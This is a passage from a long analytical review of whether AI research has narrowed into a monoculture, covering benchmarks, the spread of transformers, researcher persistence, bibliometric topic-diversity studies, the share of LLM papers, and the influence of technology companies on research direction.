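The philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn offered a more general reason to expect convergence. As Bao, Lu and Li (2026) summarise his account in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, researchers in periods of "normal science" share a framework and extend it step by step, until results that do not fit pile up and a crisis brings in a new framework. Sharing a framework lets researchers work on details instead of continually arguing about fundamentals, as rival schools must. Detailed work also exposes the framework's failures, because researchers need a precise expectation before they can notice an anomaly.

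Early AI resembled a field before its first framework. McCarthy complained that the leading groups had "separate empires" and did not talk to each other enough. According to a history that Koch and Peterson cite, DARPA's managers in the 1980s lacked the expertise to judge the work they paid for, and the grantees had an understanding not to embarrass one another in front of them. The managers judged progress partly by how nervous a speaker looked and how much he sweated. Even a crude accuracy score was a much better way to judge it.

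Deep learning fits Kuhn's account less well, because its researchers share a technique and a way of scoring results more than a theory. In 2017 Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht, accepting an award at the NeurIPS conference, compared the field to alchemy. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, replied that rejecting working methods because nobody understands them yet is like looking for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them elsewhere. That is a good defence of deep learning as engineering, but it doesn't give the field the means of correcting its mistakes that Kuhn described. A low score shows that a model failed but not which assumption was wrong, and as long as bigger models score better, researchers can treat most failures as a reason to build a bigger one.

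Andrew Gordon Wilson, another researcher in the collection by Goldblum and colleagues, thinks people exaggerate how mysterious deep learning is. Networks often have more parameters than training examples, which might be expected to make them memorise the data. Wilson points out that such models were already common in nonparametric statistics, which was very popular just before 2012. Double descent, in which error falls, rises and then falls again as a model grows, also seems odd, but researchers have reproduced it with simple linear models. If Wilson is right, deep learning has more in common with nonparametric statistics than talk of one displacing the other suggests. He still complains of a "herd mentality", with too many people working on essentially the same thing.

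### What benchmarks settled

Koch and Peterson, whose history supplies much of the case against convergence, nonetheless conclude that AI's most dramatic progress came after the field gave up its autonomy, and largely because it did. Autonomy here means that researchers choose their own problems and judge one another's results. They even suggest that work on commercial tasks brought the field closer to general AI than theories of the mind had. They think it is impossible to say whether a monoculture is better or worse than basic science at producing knowledge.

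Benchmarks also solved a problem caused by the field's growth. In *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), senior researchers in natural language processing recall conferences where everybody knew each other and a demonstration counted as a success if no machine had done the same thing before. The field then grew until nobody could keep track of who had done what first. Some of the researchers describe benchmarks as a way to organise progress once personal networks could no longer do it.

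Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, who wrote *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, argues that benchmarks worked because they rank models well, even though they are bad at measuring how accurate a model is. Statisticians advise keeping a test set hidden, because people who see their scores repeatedly can tune their models to its quirks. Machine learning researchers put their test sets on the internet and competed on them for years. Still, the order of popular models on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, largely matches their order on ImageNet, which in turn carries over to many other datasets. Researchers also built a dataset, ImageNot, from noisy web data, making it as unlike ImageNet as they could in everything but size. When they trained the main networks of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the ranking was the same.

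This is good evidence that the field did not converge on the quirks of one dataset. It does not address Dotan and Milli's worry that the amount of data determines which kind of method performs best, because ImageNot was built to match ImageNet in size. The retest also compared neural networks only with each other, not with the methods they had replaced. Small differences in score are less reliable in any case. Diaz-Rodriguez cites experiments in which changing the random numbers that start a training run could change scores by more than the improvements that papers report.

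Hardt does not extend the defence to LLMs. LLMs train on so much of the internet that a weak model may have seen more questions like those in the test than a strong one, though researchers can correct for this by first training every model on the same practice material. A harder problem is that LLM benchmarks combine many tasks into one ranking, and the order of two models can change when others are added. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks out of three. A's average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67, so A leads. Now add two weak models that come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. A's average worsens to 2 while B's stays at 1.67, so B leads. Hardt's defence therefore supports the choice of deep learning in the 2010s much better than the later convergence on LLMs.

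### One architecture for everything

Researchers once used mainly convolutional networks for vision and recurrent networks for language. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters all over an image, while recurrent networks read a sequence one step at a time. Researchers now use transformers for both vision and language, so they can try an improvement from one area in the other without much redesign. This makes each advance more useful than it would be if each area used its own architecture.

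Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Should attention be all we need?*, accept that this "unification" has benefits. Vision researchers can read papers on language and borrow techniques from them, and a shared tool lets people work together without agreeing about everything else. But they doubt that it brings the deeper benefits of unification in physics. The kinetic theory of gases explained several gas laws by a single mechanism. A transformer that handles text and images might likewise use one mechanism for both, or it might contain separate mechanisms within the same network, and when Fishman and Hancox-Li wrote, nobody could tell which.

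Nor do they accept that the field is converging on the design of the brain. An artificial neuron adds up its weighted inputs and then applies a nonlinear function f, while a biological neuron also transforms each input before the sum:

artificial: f(Σ wᵢ xᵢ)  biological: f(Σ wᵢ gᵢ(xᵢ))

Adding the extra function g would often take one line of code, but few researchers have adopted it. Fishman and Hancox-Li conclude that researchers care about what performs well, not what resembles biology. This weakens one argument for unification but supports the view that the field converged because of results.

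Fishman and Hancox-Li worry mainly about what other sciences lose. Scientists often check a conclusion by reaching it through different methods, which philosophers call triangulation. If two methods each give a wrong answer 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong only 1% of the time. If they share a flaw, the figure could be as high as 10%. The alternatives need not be as good as the best method for this to work, but they must be flexible, fast and refined enough to give meaningful answers. Fishman and Hancox-Li think several adequate methods probably serve science better than a single best one. They also report that under some conditions a group of true experts does substantially better than a diverse group of non-experts, which limits the argument.

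Engineers using a general-purpose architecture are also tempted to work without subject experts. Linguists once helped to design language systems, and one might have warned that a system would misread a dialect. The resulting models are often harder to interpret, because they no longer start from features that people chose and understood. If many organisations use the same model to screen job applicants, someone it wrongly rejects for one job may be rejected by all of them.

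These drawbacks largely affect users and other sciences, while AI researchers get most of the benefit of shared tools. A field could therefore converge on what works for its own members and still be too narrow for everyone else.

### Researchers who changed direction

Some variety may not be worth keeping. People stay with an old method because they know it well or can't afford the equipment for a new one, and neither is much evidence of the method's merits. The variety of the 1990s and 2000s came partly from scarce data and slow computers.

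To study the role of habit, Bao and colleagues tracked 5,359 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, between 2003 and 2012, following their papers there until 2022. For each year, they used embeddings to score how similar a researcher's new papers were to her earlier ones, from 0 to 100. They called this score persistence and compared it with the number of papers she published and their citation rank within the same conference and year. Their statistical model compares each researcher with herself over time and adjusts for the year, her previous results and her co-authors.

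After 2013, a persistence score 10 points higher went with about 0.28 more papers a year and a citation rank about 1.8 percentile points lower. The difference in citation rank was near zero until 2015 and grew to about 2.8 points by 2022. Researchers who had published the most and those in long-standing teams changed direction least. That looks like inertia, but it wasn't necessarily a mistake, because when Bao and colleagues multiplied a researcher's papers by their citation rank, the total rose with persistence. Changing direction brought more attention per paper but less overall.

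The citation result is also fairly weak. In a separate test, Bao and colleagues matched 926 pairs of researchers with similar records before 2013. The more persistent member of each pair published about 0.84 more papers a year, but the difference in citation rank was only about one point and could easily have arisen by chance. Persistence also doesn't mean loyalty to older methods. Someone who had worked on neural networks since 2005 and continued to do so would score high, while someone who moved from one older statistical method to another would score low. The study therefore can't directly show how researchers who took up deep learning fared against those who did not.

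Even a large citation gain would not show that the move was right for the field. The topics of NeurIPS and ICML grew steadily closer to those of ICLR, which deep learning's pioneers had founded in 2013, so the people choosing and citing papers were changing their interests too. Bao and colleagues compared papers on the same topic in the same year and found that topic popularity explained about a fifth of the penalty. They say they cannot tell how much of the rest reflects reviewers' preferences and how much reflects real differences in quality. A percentile rank is also relative, so if every paper at a conference became twice as valuable, the average rank would not change. What earns a researcher credit may also differ from what the field needs, as in the economic models of research. Everyone who left an older method could have gained citations while the field lost the last people who knew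 how to make it work.

### Where the two views predict different things

Both sides accept that deep learning has succeeded, so its success can't settle the dispute. Critics say part of its lead came from the extra people, money and software it received. Defenders say it received those resources because of its results. Fishman and Hancox-Li argue that we can only know whether the alternatives would do better by investing similar time and energy in them.

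Such a test should vary the amount of computation as well as the effort spent on tuning. If the field narrowed too early, a neglected method should catch up quickly once it is properly tuned, and should keep improving with more data and computation. If the field converged on what works, tuning should help the neglected method a little, but its gains from more data and computation should then level off while deep learning keeps improving. A comparison at only one scale could not distinguish these outcomes, because a less developed method might start lower and still improve as fast.

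Researchers have run smaller tests of this kind within deep learning. Transformers overtook convolutional networks on images, but when researchers gave a convolutional network some of the same engineering improvements, it became competitive again on large image datasets. In metric learning, where a system learns to judge how similar two things are, more than a decade of apparent progress mostly disappeared once researchers accounted for the greater computation behind newer methods. Both cases support the critics' claim that leaderboards exaggerate the advantage of the fashionable method. They are much weaker evidence on whether a method from outside deep learning could catch up.

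The two views also differ on what should happen when a better method appears. A field that follows results should switch within a few years, while a locked-in field should keep paying for small gains from the old method. François Chollet, a prominent deep learning researcher, told Koch and Peterson that he expected new directions only once the current approach stopped producing gains, and that with enough money one could always get a little more from scale. The field switched quickly from recurrent networks to transformers, which favours the defenders, but this was an easy case because transformers ran on the same chips and were also trained by backpropagation. A method that needed different hardware would be a much better test.

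These tests would not settle the whole disagreement. Koch and Peterson object to deep learning partly because it is opaque and uses a lot of energy, and someone can share that objection and still think no rival will ever match its accuracy. An experiment could measure how much less accurate a more explainable method is, but people would still disagree about whether the explanation was worth the lost accuracy.

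## Whether the range of topics has shrunk

Researchers have counted topics in several large collections of papers and reached different answers about whether AI research has narrowed, partly because the collections differ and partly because a "topic" can be a method, a task or a field in which people use AI. People on both sides of the dispute over narrowing mostly assume it has happened, and argue about whether it should have.

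### Diversity on arXiv up to 2020

The best-known measurement is by Klinger and colleagues, whose data end in August 2020, before most of the growth in research on LLMs. They downloaded all 1.84 million papers then on arXiv. To identify those about AI, they started with four categories that clearly belong to the field: one for artificial intelligence, one for neural and evolutionary computing, and two for machine learning. These contained just under 89,000 papers. But authors choose the categories for their papers, and someone who trains a neural network to find tumours may file the paper under medical physics. Klinger and colleagues therefore looked for terms that were unusually common in the four core categories, and added papers from elsewhere that used those terms unusually often. By this definition, AI made up 20% of the papers posted on arXiv in the first half of 2020.

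Their topic model, topSBM, links words that occur in the same abstracts and divides the resulting network into tightly connected groups that serve as topics. It infers the number of topics from the data, whereas users of the standard method, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), have to choose it. Adding up the topic mixes of a year's papers gives each topic's share of that year's research.

Klinger and colleagues then calculated three measures of diversity, each in three versions. For balance, they used the Herfindahl index over all topics, the same index with each paper counted only under its main topic, and Shannon entropy. For Weitzman diversity, they used three definitions of the distance between topics. For Rao-Stirling diversity, they used two definitions of distance and a third version that counted only main topics. A trend that appears in all nine versions is unlikely to be an artifact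 of one formula.

Balance and Rao-Stirling diversity both rose strongly after 2012 and stayed flat from 2017. Weitzman diversity rose earlier and more smoothly before it levelled off. One version of it rose again towards the end and dropped in 2020, but the data for that year stop in August, and a partial year contains fewer topics.

Diversity therefore increased during the first five years of the deep learning boom, which suggests that deep learning did not simply drive out everything else. Topics from computer vision and language processing grew rapidly as a share of the whole. Security, robotics, recommendation systems, and work on health, education and ethics also gained share, while symbolic AI lost share and statistical methods outside deep learning lost a little. Deep learning seems to have given researchers many new problems, and they spread out over these even as more of them used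 the same tools.

Klinger and colleagues checked this result in three ways. They redefined the field by citations, starting from 10,000 of their papers and adding others linked to these by more than one citation. They replaced topSBM with LDA on a sample of 50,000 papers, and they repeated the analysis with 1,000 papers from each year between 2010 and 2020. They ran each test twenty times, with a random number of topics between 200 and 400. Diversity again rose in the mid-2010s and then levelled off or, in some cases, fell, although some versions of Weitzman diversity did not follow this pattern.

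They conclude that diversity has stagnated and perhaps started to decline. That is a much weaker claim than a collapse, and even the stagnation should be treated with some caution. The flat period lasts less than four years. To compare nine series with different units, they measured each in standard deviations from its own average. This shows when diversity rose but not by how much, so a rise from 100 effective topics to 102 could look as steep as one from 100 to 200. They also concede that relative measures may understate the range of ideas in a growing field. Sampling the same number of papers from each year does not correct for changes in who posts on arXiv.

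Zhou and colleagues found that inequality among topics rose in conferences and journals after about 2012, and they suggest that the growing dominance of deep learning may be the reason. Of their 150 topics, 45 gained share, 71 stayed roughly stable and 34 lost share. The stable topics include image processing, search, and genetic algorithms, which improve solutions by imitating natural selection. This suggests that inequality grew because some topics gained share while most of the others kept theirs.

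### Computer science from 2015 to 2025

Bekkerman and colleagues extend the record to 2025 and use full texts instead of abstracts. Of their 2.5 million papers, 440,000 are in computer science, 280,000 in mathematics and 530,000 in physics, and the rest are in the health and life sciences. They described each paper by its scientific terms, which they identified by matching the text against the titles of Wikipedia pages and sections. For each year and discipline, they compared 100,000 random pairs of papers.

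In computer science, the mean distance between papers fell at an almost constant rate over the decade, dropping by 0.016 from about 0.98. In mathematics and physics, it hardly changed. Comparing papers by all their words instead of their scientific terms gave similar results.

A fall of 0.016 sounds negligible, but the scale is misleading near its upper end. Suppose that two papers share some of their terms and use those terms equally often. If the shared terms make up a fraction c of each text, the Jensen-Shannon distance is

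d = √(1 − c)

A distance of 0.98 then means that the two papers share about 4% of their terms, and 0.964 means about 7%. Real papers do not share terms so neatly, but by this rough estimate the overlap between two randomly chosen computer science papers grew by more than three quarters in ten years.

The decline began well before LLMs came into wide use. The distance fell by about 0.0019 a year up to 2022 and by about 0.0011 a year after that, so LLMs have not sped up the trend so far. The slowdown is less certain. It is based on only three annual figures, and it is statistically significant in the main analysis but not when Bekkerman and colleagues give more weight to the years they measured most precisely.

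They attribute the decline to computer science converging on areas such as deep learning and generative AI, and their ranking of the field's most common terms supports this.

| Term | Rank in 2015 | Rank in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| machine learning | 6 | 6 |
| neural networks | 26 | 26 |
| deep learning | 152 | 31 |
| language model | 970 | 28 |
| large language models | not in top 1,000 | 21 |
| data mining | 85 | 239 |
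| image processing | 133 | 491 |

Klinger and colleagues measured AI research, while Bekkerman and colleagues measured all of computer science, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Both teams used arXiv, but for 2015 to 2017 one found falling diversity and the other rising diversity. AI's share of computer science has grown, which can make computer science more uniform even if AI itself is as varied as before.

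An invented example shows that this effect could be large. Suppose two AI papers are on average 0.96 apart and any other two papers are 0.985 apart. If AI grows from 30% of computer science to 70%, the chance that two random papers are both about AI rises from 9% to 49%, and the mean distance falls from about 0.983 to 0.973. That is more than half of the decline that Bekkerman and colleagues observed, although the AI papers are no closer to each other than before. Their result is good evidence that computer science has narrowed towards AI, but much weaker evidence that AI itself has narrowed.

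Some of the decline may also have little to do with topics. Several of the terms that rose fastest are conference names. "Neural information processing systems", the full name of NeurIPS, went from 107th place to 15th, and "international conference on machine learning" went from 257th to 56th. Such names appear mostly in reference lists, and the average list in computer science grew from 682 words to 1,261. Papers also became more alike in form, as the share that follow a common order of five sections rose from 25% to 55%. Bekkerman and colleagues removed stock phrases only from the biomedical papers. Doing the same for computer science would probably shrink its decline too, though perhaps by less, because researchers who publish in and cite the same few conferences may really have moved closer together.

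### Which topics grew and which lost ground

*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, by Rasul Khanbayov and Hasan Kurban, directly counts AI topics in 80,814 papers accepted by five leading conferences between 2017 and 2025. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR cover machine learning in general, ACL covers language processing, and CVPR covers computer vision. Khanbayov and Kurban extracted keywords for each paper and merged different spellings of the same term. Together the conferences accepted 2,445 papers in 2017 and 19,800 in 2025.

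One study of AI conference papers found that some topics stay marginal for years and then surge at several conferences at once. Up to 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model", but 944 did in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Papers on diffusion models rose from 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025. Reinforcement learning grew steadily, from 138 papers in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025, but the conferences grew nearly as fast, so its share of all papers rose only from 5.6% to 6.1%.

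Older topics fared differently at different conferences. At ACL, the number of papers on neural machine translation peaked at 64 in 2019 and has been flat since 2022, while the conference has more than doubled in size. The number of papers on some narrower tasks, such as coreference resolution (working out which words in a text refer to the same thing), has also levelled off or declined. The five largest topics at ACL account for a growing share of its papers.

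At NeurIPS, the largest of the five, established areas such as optimisation and graph neural networks (networks for data made up of linked items) kept large numbers of papers even as their shares fell. Khanbayov and Kurban consider this the clearest evidence that LLMs have not replaced everything else. They still conclude that the field as a whole is consolidating around fewer themes. They may be right, but they infer this from counts of the leading topics and don't calculate the diversity of all topics together. The evidence for consolidation is also much stronger for ACL than for NeurIPS.

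The decline at ACL may also be partly a change of labels. When translation systems were a separate kind of model, papers about them got the keyword "neural machine translation". A researcher who studies how well an LLM translates may now choose "large language models" instead, so a keyword count would show translation shrinking even though people were still working on it.

In *How Does Research Evolve?*, Muntakim, Khan and colleagues (2026) sorted 32,559 papers from conferences in language processing, machine learning and computer vision into topics, and compared the number of papers on each topic in 2022–2024 with the number in 2019–2021. In the sample, a topic centred on diffusion models grew to 2.7 times its former size, and one centred on training small models with the help of LLMs to 2.4 times. The five topics that declined most were all in machine learning, and shrank to between 0.51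 and 0.88 times their former size.

But Muntakim and colleagues aimed to sample about the same number of papers from each area every year, so their ratios mostly measure changes in share. Their machine learning papers all come from NeurIPS, so one can also estimate the change in absolute numbers. Khanbayov and Kurban counted 5,660 accepted NeurIPS papers in the earlier period and 9,940 in the later one, or 1.76 times as many. If the sample was equally large in both periods, multiplying each ratio by 1.76 gives the change in the number of papers.

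| Declining topic, by its most typical paper | Ratio in the sample | Estimated change in number of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Inference by greedy search | 0.51 | −10% |
| Training models under fairness constraints | 0.58 | +2% |
| Reinforcement learning from recorded data | 0.65 | +14% |
| Training very deep networks | 0.85 | +49% |
| Neural networks for graphs | 0.88 | +55% |

On this estimate, only one of the five topics shrank in absolute terms. These five declined the most relative to other topics, so the rest of the conference probably narrowed little in absolute terms over those years. The same may not be true of language processing, where the whole area moved towards LLMs.

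New topics have also appeared. Khanbayov and Kurban list 126 that were small in 2025 but growing fast at several conferences. Papers on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what individual parts of a network do, rose from 13 in 2023 to 100 in 2025. Papers on retrieval-augmented generation, in which an LLM looks up documents before it answers, rose from 1 to 97. Many of these topics will not last. When Khanbayov and Kurban applied the same rule to the data up to 2022, only 19 of the 71 topics they found went on to at least triple.

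Most of the leading new topics are also extensions of LLMs or ways of studying them. One exception is the state space model, a design that could replace the transformer for long texts because the computation it needs grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the transformer's grows with the square of the length. In 2025, 42 papers were about state space models, or about one in 470. New topics keep appearing, but few of them are alternatives to the transformer.

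Du and colleagues also counted as many as 408 new topics in one month and found that the typical topic loses half its prominence within a month of its peak. Lines of research do not usually come and go that quickly, so both figures probably reflect changes in the wording of their LLM's topic labels.

Even for a single well-known topic, the trend can depend on how researchers define it. Khanbayov and Kurban found steady growth in graph neural networks. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* reports a relatively flat or declining trend for the same topic. It covers 2020 to 2025, draws on more conferences than Khanbayov and Kurban do, and uses an LLM to help group papers by meaning. This grouping may leave out papers that only use graph networks as a tool.

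### How much of the field works on language models

Estimates of the share of papers about LLMs range from 7% to 75%. These estimates cover different sets of papers and use different definitions, so they don't necessarily conflict.

In Khanbayov and Kurban's data, the label "large language models" covered 1,296 of the 19,800 papers from 2025, or about 7%. Counting every paper with "language model" somewhere in its keywords raises the figure to 3,720, or about 19%, because it includes terms such as "vision-language model". Reinforcement learning also has a higher count under the broader method, with about 595 papers in 2025 under its own label and 1,202 when its sub-topics are included.

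Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits*, used an LLM to identify which of 168,331 papers from 77 computer science conferences were related to LLMs, based on their titles and abstracts. The number of such papers rose from 503 in 2019 to 7,109 in 2024. The 2019 figure is this high partly because they count BERT, an early and fairly small language model, as an LLM.

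The highest figure comes from Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLLMs*, a survey of research on the limitations of LLMs. They started with almost 250,000 papers from 2022 to early 2025 and kept those that contained at least one of 90 keywords. An LLM then rated each remaining abstract from 0 to 5 by how much it discussed the limitations of LLMs. Kostikova and colleagues count every paper rated 1 or more as LLM research, and a rating of 1 means only that the abstract mentions LLMs.

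| Study | Papers | What counts as LLM research | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khanbayov and Kurban | Five AI conferences, 2025 | The label "large language models" | 7% |
| Khanbayov and Kurban | Five AI conferences, 2025 | Any keyword containing "language model" | 19% |
| Xia and colleagues | Computer vision conferences, 2024 | Related to LLMs, judging by title and abstract | about 10% |
| Xia and colleagues | Machine learning conferences, 2024 | Same | about 20% |
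| Xia and colleagues | Language processing conferences, 2024 | Same | over 60% |
| Kostikova and colleagues | Four AI categories on arXiv, late 2024 | Any mention of LLMs in the abstract | over 30% |
| Kostikova and colleagues | "ACL" group of conferences, late 2024 | Same | 75% |

The 75% figure probably reflects the weight of EMNLP, a large conference on language processing, in the last months of 2024. The "ACL" group combines ACL with other language processing conferences and with ICLR, which covers machine learning in general. In Kostikova and colleagues' table for 2024, 81% of EMNLP papers passed the first keyword filter, compared with 30% of ICLR papers and 62% of the whole group. Later steps could only remove papers, so the group's share for 2024 as a whole must be below 62%.

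The studies agree more closely when they cover similar papers. Xia and colleagues put LLM research at about 20% of papers at machine learning conferences, and Kostikova and colleagues put it at under 20% in arXiv's machine learning category. Both find that a large majority of language processing research involves LLMs, and Kostikova and colleagues put the share at about 80% in arXiv's language processing category by early 2025. Language processing is therefore the part of AI that could most plausibly be called a monoculture built on LLMs. In machine learning as a whole, LLMs were the largest topic but accounted for a minority of papers, although these counts end in 2024 or 2025 and the share was rising quickly.

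The definition of an LLM paper can determine the result of a diversity measure. If 100 other topics equally divided the papers that weren't about LLMs, the effective number of topics, calculated here as 1 divided by the Herfindahl index, would be about 74 with LLMs at 7% of all papers, 23 at 19%, and less than 2 at 75%. The broad definition is reasonable for estimating how many researchers depend on LLMs, but it is a poor guide to the variety of topics because it puts studies of legal translation and robot planning in the same category whenever both mention an LLM.

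### More fields of application, fewer methods

The main contrary result comes from a 2022 paper by Wang, Maynard and colleagues, *Empirical evidence of the increasing diversity in Artificial Intelligence knowledge*, which examined 324,666 AI publications in Web of Science, a database that assigns subject areas to papers mainly by journal. Shannon entropy over these areas was rising. The number of areas had been flat since the mid-1990s, so entropy rose because AI papers were spreading more evenly over areas that AI had already reached. Papers that combined several areas had also come to outnumber papers in a single area.

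The social sciences, however, fell steadily in the ranking, although some of them had made up a substantial part of early AI research. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that work on the ethical, economic and other social consequences of AI has not kept up with technical work. Klinger and colleagues found that topics related to society and ethics were gaining share on arXiv, but these topics started from a low base there because arXiv has always mainly hosted work in the natural sciences, mathematics and computing.

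Entropy over subject areas can rise while the range of methods narrows. Suppose AI research begins with 100 papers, all in computer science and divided equally among five methods. Later there are 1,000 papers, all using neural networks and divided equally among ten subject areas, from medicine to farming. The effective number of subject areas has risen from 1 to 10, while the effective number of methods has fallen from 5 to 1. Wang and colleagues would find this field more diverse than before, but Koch and Peterson would call it a monoculture.

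Something like this probably happened, in a much milder form. It would explain why diversity on arXiv rose while deep learning was spreading, since a topic model of abstracts picks up applications as well as methods. It also fits a more recent finding about other sciences. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) reports that in most scientific fields, research that uses AI is less varied than other research. The share of papers in the five largest topics is typically about 20 percentage points higher among papers that use AI than among the rest. There is no such gap between papers that use other methods and papers that report no method. AI has reached many fields, but within each its use is concentrated in a few topics, perhaps the ones with plenty of data.

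The evidence that methods have converged is less systematic than the evidence that applications have spread. Koch and Peterson counted papers on five broad approaches, but their data end in 2018. More recent signs come from particular areas. Du and colleagues found that papers on diffusion models, which used to rely on U-Net, increasingly mention transformers. In Khanbayov and Kurban's data, CVPR had no papers on LLMs before 2020, but vision-language models were its second most common topic when all years through 2025 are counted together. Nobody has yet tracked the diversity of methods, separately from applications, across the whole field up to the present.

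Shared methods have not merged the research communities either. Muntakim and colleagues compared how often papers cite each area with the rate expected if authors picked citations at random from the study's collection. In 2022–2024, papers in language processing, machine learning and computer vision each cited their own area at least twice as often as expected. Vision papers cited language processing papers at about a ninth of the expected rate. If specialists mostly read each other, they may keep somewhat different questions and habits even when they all use transformers. They may also miss what other areas have learned about the same tools.

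The NOMIS Foundation's *Mapping the Evolution of AI* (2026) says there is not yet enough evidence to tell whether the narrowing of AI research is "real or perceived". It describes a project at the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna, led by Stefan Thurner and Helga Nowotny and prompted by concern about a monoculture. The team plans to trace how ideas branched and merged over all 75 years of AI research, using papers, citations, patents, funding records and the informal reports in which much early work circulated.

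A longer record would help, because the existing studies mostly compare one part of the deep learning era with another. Klinger and colleagues have few papers from before 2012, Bekkerman and colleagues start in 2015, and Khanbayov and Kurban start in 2017. Zhou and colleagues go back to 1990, but even that is after the period of rival schools that critics often compare with the present. Early AI was tiny, so the Vienna team will have to compare a few hundred people who disagreed widely with a field that now publishes tens of thousands of papers a year. Today's field could easily contain more lines of research than early AI did and still put a much larger share of its effort into one of them.

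## Whether a few companies and universities set the direction

One line of research can attract a large share of a field because thousands of people independently find it promising, or because a few powerful organisations choose it and others follow. In AI, critics mostly suspect technology companies of setting the direction, since they have more data and computing power than universities and can profit from particular designs.

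### Companies compared with everyone else

Klinger and colleagues compared AI papers on arXiv that involved at least one company with those that involved none. For each of nine measures of diversity, they drew a random sample of 1,000 papers from each group, all from after 2015, and repeated this 30 times. On average, the company papers were less diverse on all nine measures.

The samples had equal numbers of papers but different numbers of organisations. Papers without a company author come from many universities, each with its own specialities, so together they could be varied even if a typical university is as narrow as a typical company. The samples also don't cleanly separate companies from universities, because 60% of company papers had a university co-author.

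Klinger and colleagues also compared the 188 organisations with at least 75 AI papers. They used a regression to estimate how much less diverse companies' research was from 2018 to 2020, after adjusting for the year and the number of papers. They ran the regression twice for each measure of diversity, the second time giving each organisation its own baseline. The table shows the t-values, which are the estimated effects divided by their standard errors. A t-value above 2 or below -2 would rarely arise by chance, and a negative one means that companies were less diverse.

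| Measure | Version | t-value | t-value with separate baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 1 | −0.99 | −0.80 |
| Balance | 2 | −1.79 | −1.33 |
| Balance | 3 | −1.67 | −2.25 |
| Weitzman | 1 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Weitzman | 2 | −0.15 | 0.43 |
| Weitzman | 3 | −4.41 | −2.84 |
| Rao-Stirling | 1 | −1.28 | −0.69 |
| Rao-Stirling | 2 | −0.32 | −0.28 |
| Rao-Stirling | 3 | −3.66 | −2.22 |

The effect is negative in 15 of the 18 estimates, but only five are beyond 2, and all five use the third version of a measure. (The published table puts a star for statistical significance on every estimate, even the one with a t-value of −0.15, so its stars are no guide.)

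The last column also deserves less weight than the one before it. An organisation that is a company in 2018 is still one in 2020, so a model that gives each organisation its own baseline cannot separately estimate the effect of being a company. The figures in that column probably depend on how the software divided the effect from the baselines. Without that column, two of nine estimates are clear. Company research as a whole was therefore narrower than the rest, but it is much less certain that a typical company's research was narrower than that of a university that published as much.

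The difference in topics is clearer. Companies did relatively more work on language, vision, recommendation systems, advertising and the efficient use of GPUs. Universities did relatively more on medical scans, epidemics, law and ethics, and on older techniques such as particle swarm optimisation, which searches for solutions by imitating a flock. Commercial interest doesn't explain the whole difference, since universities also did relatively more research on self-driving vehicles.

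MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford, along with Google and Microsoft, had some of the least diverse research for their size. Klinger and colleagues advise caution because the margins of error are wide. The method may also make the largest institutions look narrower than they are, because it assumes that diversity keeps rising steadily with the logarithm of the number of papers. An organisation can't cover topics that don't exist, so diversity may level off at high output. If it does, the most prolific organisations will score below the level expected for their size, whatever they work on.

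### Organisations growing more alike

In 15 of the same regression's 18 estimates, diversity inside organisations rose from year to year, even after adjusting for how much the organisations published. The diversity of the whole field was flat over those years.

Research can become more diverse inside each organisation without becoming more diverse overall if organisations become more alike. Suppose laboratory A works only on vision and laboratory B, which is the same size, works only on language. The effective number of topics is 1 in each laboratory and 2 across the field. If each laboratory then moves half its work to the other's topic, the number rises to 2 in each laboratory but stays at 2 across the field, because both laboratories now split their work in the same way.

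Shannon entropy makes this exact:

S(field) = S(inside) + S(between)

S(inside) is the average entropy of the organisations, weighted by number of papers, and S(between) measures how much their topics differ. In the example, the field's entropy stays at 0.69 while S(between) falls from 0.69 to 0 and S(inside) rises from 0 to 0.69.

Sociologists call this kind of convergence institutional isomorphism. It is not obviously bad, since each topic in the example now has two laboratories, and research on it would continue if one closed. But similar organisations may respond to the same pressures in the same way, so both laboratories could abandon a topic at once.

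The evidence for convergence is suggestive but limited. The yearly rise reaches a t-value of 2 in only two of the 18 estimates, and the data cover three years, the last of which is incomplete. Klinger and colleagues mention another explanation, that narrower organisations came to make up more of the field. That would hold down the field's total diversity even if no two organisations became more alike.

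### Citations and collaboration

Companies publish too few papers to narrow the field much through their own papers alone. Suppose universities write 80% of papers and spread them evenly over 100 topics, while companies write the other 20% and spread them evenly over only 50 of those topics. The effective number of topics (1 divided by the Herfindahl index) is then 96 instead of 100. If companies set the direction of AI research, they must do it mainly by changing what other people work on.

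Citations are the usual evidence that a few companies and universities set the direction of AI research. In Klinger and colleagues' data, papers involving a company received 26.5 citations on average, and other papers received 13.6. The medians were 1 and 0, so a minority of papers accounts for most of the gap. In a model that adjusts for a paper's age and the size of the collaboration, papers involving a company had about 2.5 times as many citations as other papers. Adjusting for topic as well reduced this to about 2.1 times, so working on popular topics explains only a small part of the companies' advantage.

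Company papers may be cited more because they influence other research, but better equipment, more publicity or better-known co-authors could also explain the difference. Company papers were also more likely to mention published code, and a researcher who cites a paper because she used its software may not have changed her topic. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), which covers about 49,800 papers from ten leading conferences between 1998 and 2022, also finds more citations for papers with Big Tech funding. It finds that those papers are more insular and more likely to cite recent work. Their insularity weakens the case for influence, because citations within a small group are poor evidence of an effect on researchers outside it.

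Companies may also spread their interests through joint projects with universities. Papers from the ten universities that worked most with companies, led by Carnegie Mellon, Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Georgia Tech, averaged 23.4 citations, against 10.3 for universities ranked below 500th. Klinger and colleagues speculate that companies draw their partners further into deep learning by giving them access to skills, data and computers. But companies probably also seek out universities that are already prominent and active in deep learning.

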